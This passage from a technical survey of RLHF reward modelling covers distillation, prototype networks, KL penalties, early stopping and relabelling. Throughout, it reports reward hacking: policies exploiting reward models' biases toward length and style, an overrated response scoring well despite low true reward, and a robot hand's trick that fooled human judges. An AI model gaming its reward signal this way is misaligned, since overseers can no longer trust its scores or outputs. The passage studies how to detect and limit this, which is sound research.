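Training on 40,000 comparisons plus ratings gave a better result than training on 400,000 comparisons alone, and matched an ensemble trained on 400,000. However, the ratings were extra data, with about 20,000 human-rated answers in the smaller setting and 240,000 machine-rated answers in the larger one. Human ratings of several qualities are also harder to collect than simple choices between answers.

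The researchers then optimised against reward models using prompts unlike those in the reward models' training data. With the joint method, the gold score rose steadily in reinforcement learning and in best-of-N with N up to 405. ODIN, a rival method that separates out only length, improved the gold score slightly in best-of-N but lowered it in reinforcement learning, evidently because the policy could still exploit other biases.

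Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions, that an answer's average rating is at least

c × preference score − ε

where c and ε are constants. If ε is small, a policy cannot achieve a very high preference score while doing badly on the rated qualities overall. If ε is large compared with the scores, the bound rules out very little.

### Borrowing judgement from a larger model

Distillation trains a small reward model to imitate a larger language model, the teacher. Developers often use the teacher only to label which answer is better. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses three further kinds of information from the teacher.

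First, the teacher rewrites a rejected answer to make it good while changing as little as possible. In one example, the question is how to get the last item of a list in the programming language Python. The rejected answer recommends L[0], which gives the first item, and the teacher changes this to L[-1]. The two answers are the same length and in the same style, so the reward model can tell them apart only by their content. Second, the teacher scores both answers, and the reward model learns to match the gap between the scores:

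loss = (gap in learned scores − gap in teacher's scores)²

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss rises again if the learned gap becomes too wide. Third, the reward model continues to train on generating text like the teacher's, so that it retains its language abilities.

The researchers used a reward model with 3 billion parameters and two different teachers. The baseline learned only from the teachers' choices.

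| Teacher | Prompts | Choices only, RewardBench | All three additions, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,000 | 50.3% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o | 10,000 | 70.3% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1,000 | 64.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10,000 | 71.8% | 80.2% |

The full method required no human labels and did better with 1,000 prompts than the baseline did with 10,000, which is the strongest result here for very small datasets. With GPT-4o and 10,000 prompts, matching the score gaps raised accuracy from 70.3% to 72.7%, the rewritten answers raised it to 76.8%, and the practice at writing raised it to 79.5%. Policies trained on the distilled reward models also scored about two points higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 after correction for length.

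The reward models still relied heavily on style. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the full method raised accuracy from 13.6% to 32.2% with GPT-4o as teacher and from 19.8% to 34.6% with Qwen, both still far below chance. With GPT-4o as teacher and starting pairs that already had reliable labels, the full method was slightly less accurate on Hard pairs than the baseline, at 42.0% against 43.2%. Distillation can move the target towards the teacher's judgement, but it can't correct mistakes that the teacher also makes.

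*Prototypical Reward Network for Data-Efficient RLHF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an older attempt to get more from a small number of labels. Its reward model learns prototypes, which are typical examples that represent groups of similar answers. The model replaces its representation of an answer with a weighted average of the prototypes, giving nearby ones the most weight. If an answer is too far from every prototype during training, the model adds a new prototype.

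On a summarisation dataset of 193,841 comparisons, a reward model with prototypes reached 68.72% accuracy when trained on a fifth of the data, about the same as the 68.88% an ordinary reward model reached with all of it. But the ordinary model also reached 67.46% with a fifth of the data, so there was little room for improvement. With 5% of the data, or 9,692 comparisons, prototypes raised accuracy from 65.36% to 67.67%. The method helps a reward model generalise from familiar examples, but it doesn't identify which features of those examples people value.

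### KL penalties and early stopping

Limits on optimisation do not change the reward model's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a KL penalty does not correct the reward model's errors and also holds the policy back from changes that would be real improvements.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for the effect of ideal training with a penalty of strength τ:

change in true reward = Cov(true reward, exp(learned score / τ) / average of exp(learned score / τ))

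The covariance and the average are both computed over responses from the starting policy, so developers could estimate the result before any training by sampling responses and having people judge them.

Suppose the starting policy writes three kinds of response to a prompt.

| Response | Share of responses | True reward | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 9.9% | 1 | 1 |
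| Overrated | 0.1% | −2 | 4 |

The average true reward is about 0.10 before training. It rises to 0.14 with τ = 2 and 0.13 with τ = 1, but falls to −1.13 with τ = 0.5. The learned score of the overrated response stays at 4 throughout, and a strong penalty only keeps the policy from writing that response often.

The estimate depends on which responses are sampled. If developers judged 500 responses, there would be a 61% chance that none was of the overrated kind. In that case, they would predict an average true reward of about 0.45 at τ = 0.5, but the actual average would be −1.13. Limited coverage can therefore mislead developers when they choose the penalty as well as when they fit the reward model. Aouad and colleagues' rule, which ties the permitted KL divergence to the number of comparisons, has a similar limitation because it does not show where a particular reward model's errors lie.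 A penalty can also fail if the policy can exploit it, as Tien and colleagues found with their learned penalty in robot tasks.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, early stopping had much the same effect as a KL penalty. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the learned reward usually keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall, so developers need a second evaluator whose errors differ from the reward model's. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of the comparisons, then used one to train the policy and the other to check it. The two scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. But both reward models had the same pretraining, so the check may have missed errors they shared.

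Eisenstein and colleagues judged their policies with two models: a large reward model trained on the same comparisons as the reward model being optimised, and PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on them. They found more cases in which further training made responses worse when PaLM 2 was the judge. Developers who rely on a judge trained on the same comparisons may therefore stop training too late.

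### Refreshing the labels as the policy changes

Iterated relabelling also responds to changes in the policy, but it adds new data. Developers train the policy for a while, collect comparisons of its new responses, refit the reward model and repeat. If the policy has begun to exploit a mistake in the reward model, the new comparisons will include responses that do so.

In the chatbot example, correctness and length disagree in only about three of 150 random pairs, so the typical error in the weight on length is about 0.66. Suppose the policy learns to write long wrong answers, so that the two features disagree in half of the new pairs. A fresh set of 150 pairs then contains 75 disagreements, and the typical error falls to about 0.18. Each label is much more informative because of the policy's bad behaviour, and the refitted reward model can rank the correct answer first. Relabelling can therefore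 correct a wrong target, but a KL penalty or early stopping cannot.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Comparisons of the system's own behaviour helped in Pong and in Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, but not in Tien and colleagues' preliminary trial. For language models, Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of extra rounds but did not test it.

Relabelling also depends on judges who can recognise the failure. People who saw the robot hand through only one camera would have kept approving its trick however many rounds they judged. If developers replace the old comparisons instead of adding to them, the reward model may also lose its coverage of early, unskilled behaviour. McKinney and colleagues suspect this is why their finished reward models failed to train new policies.
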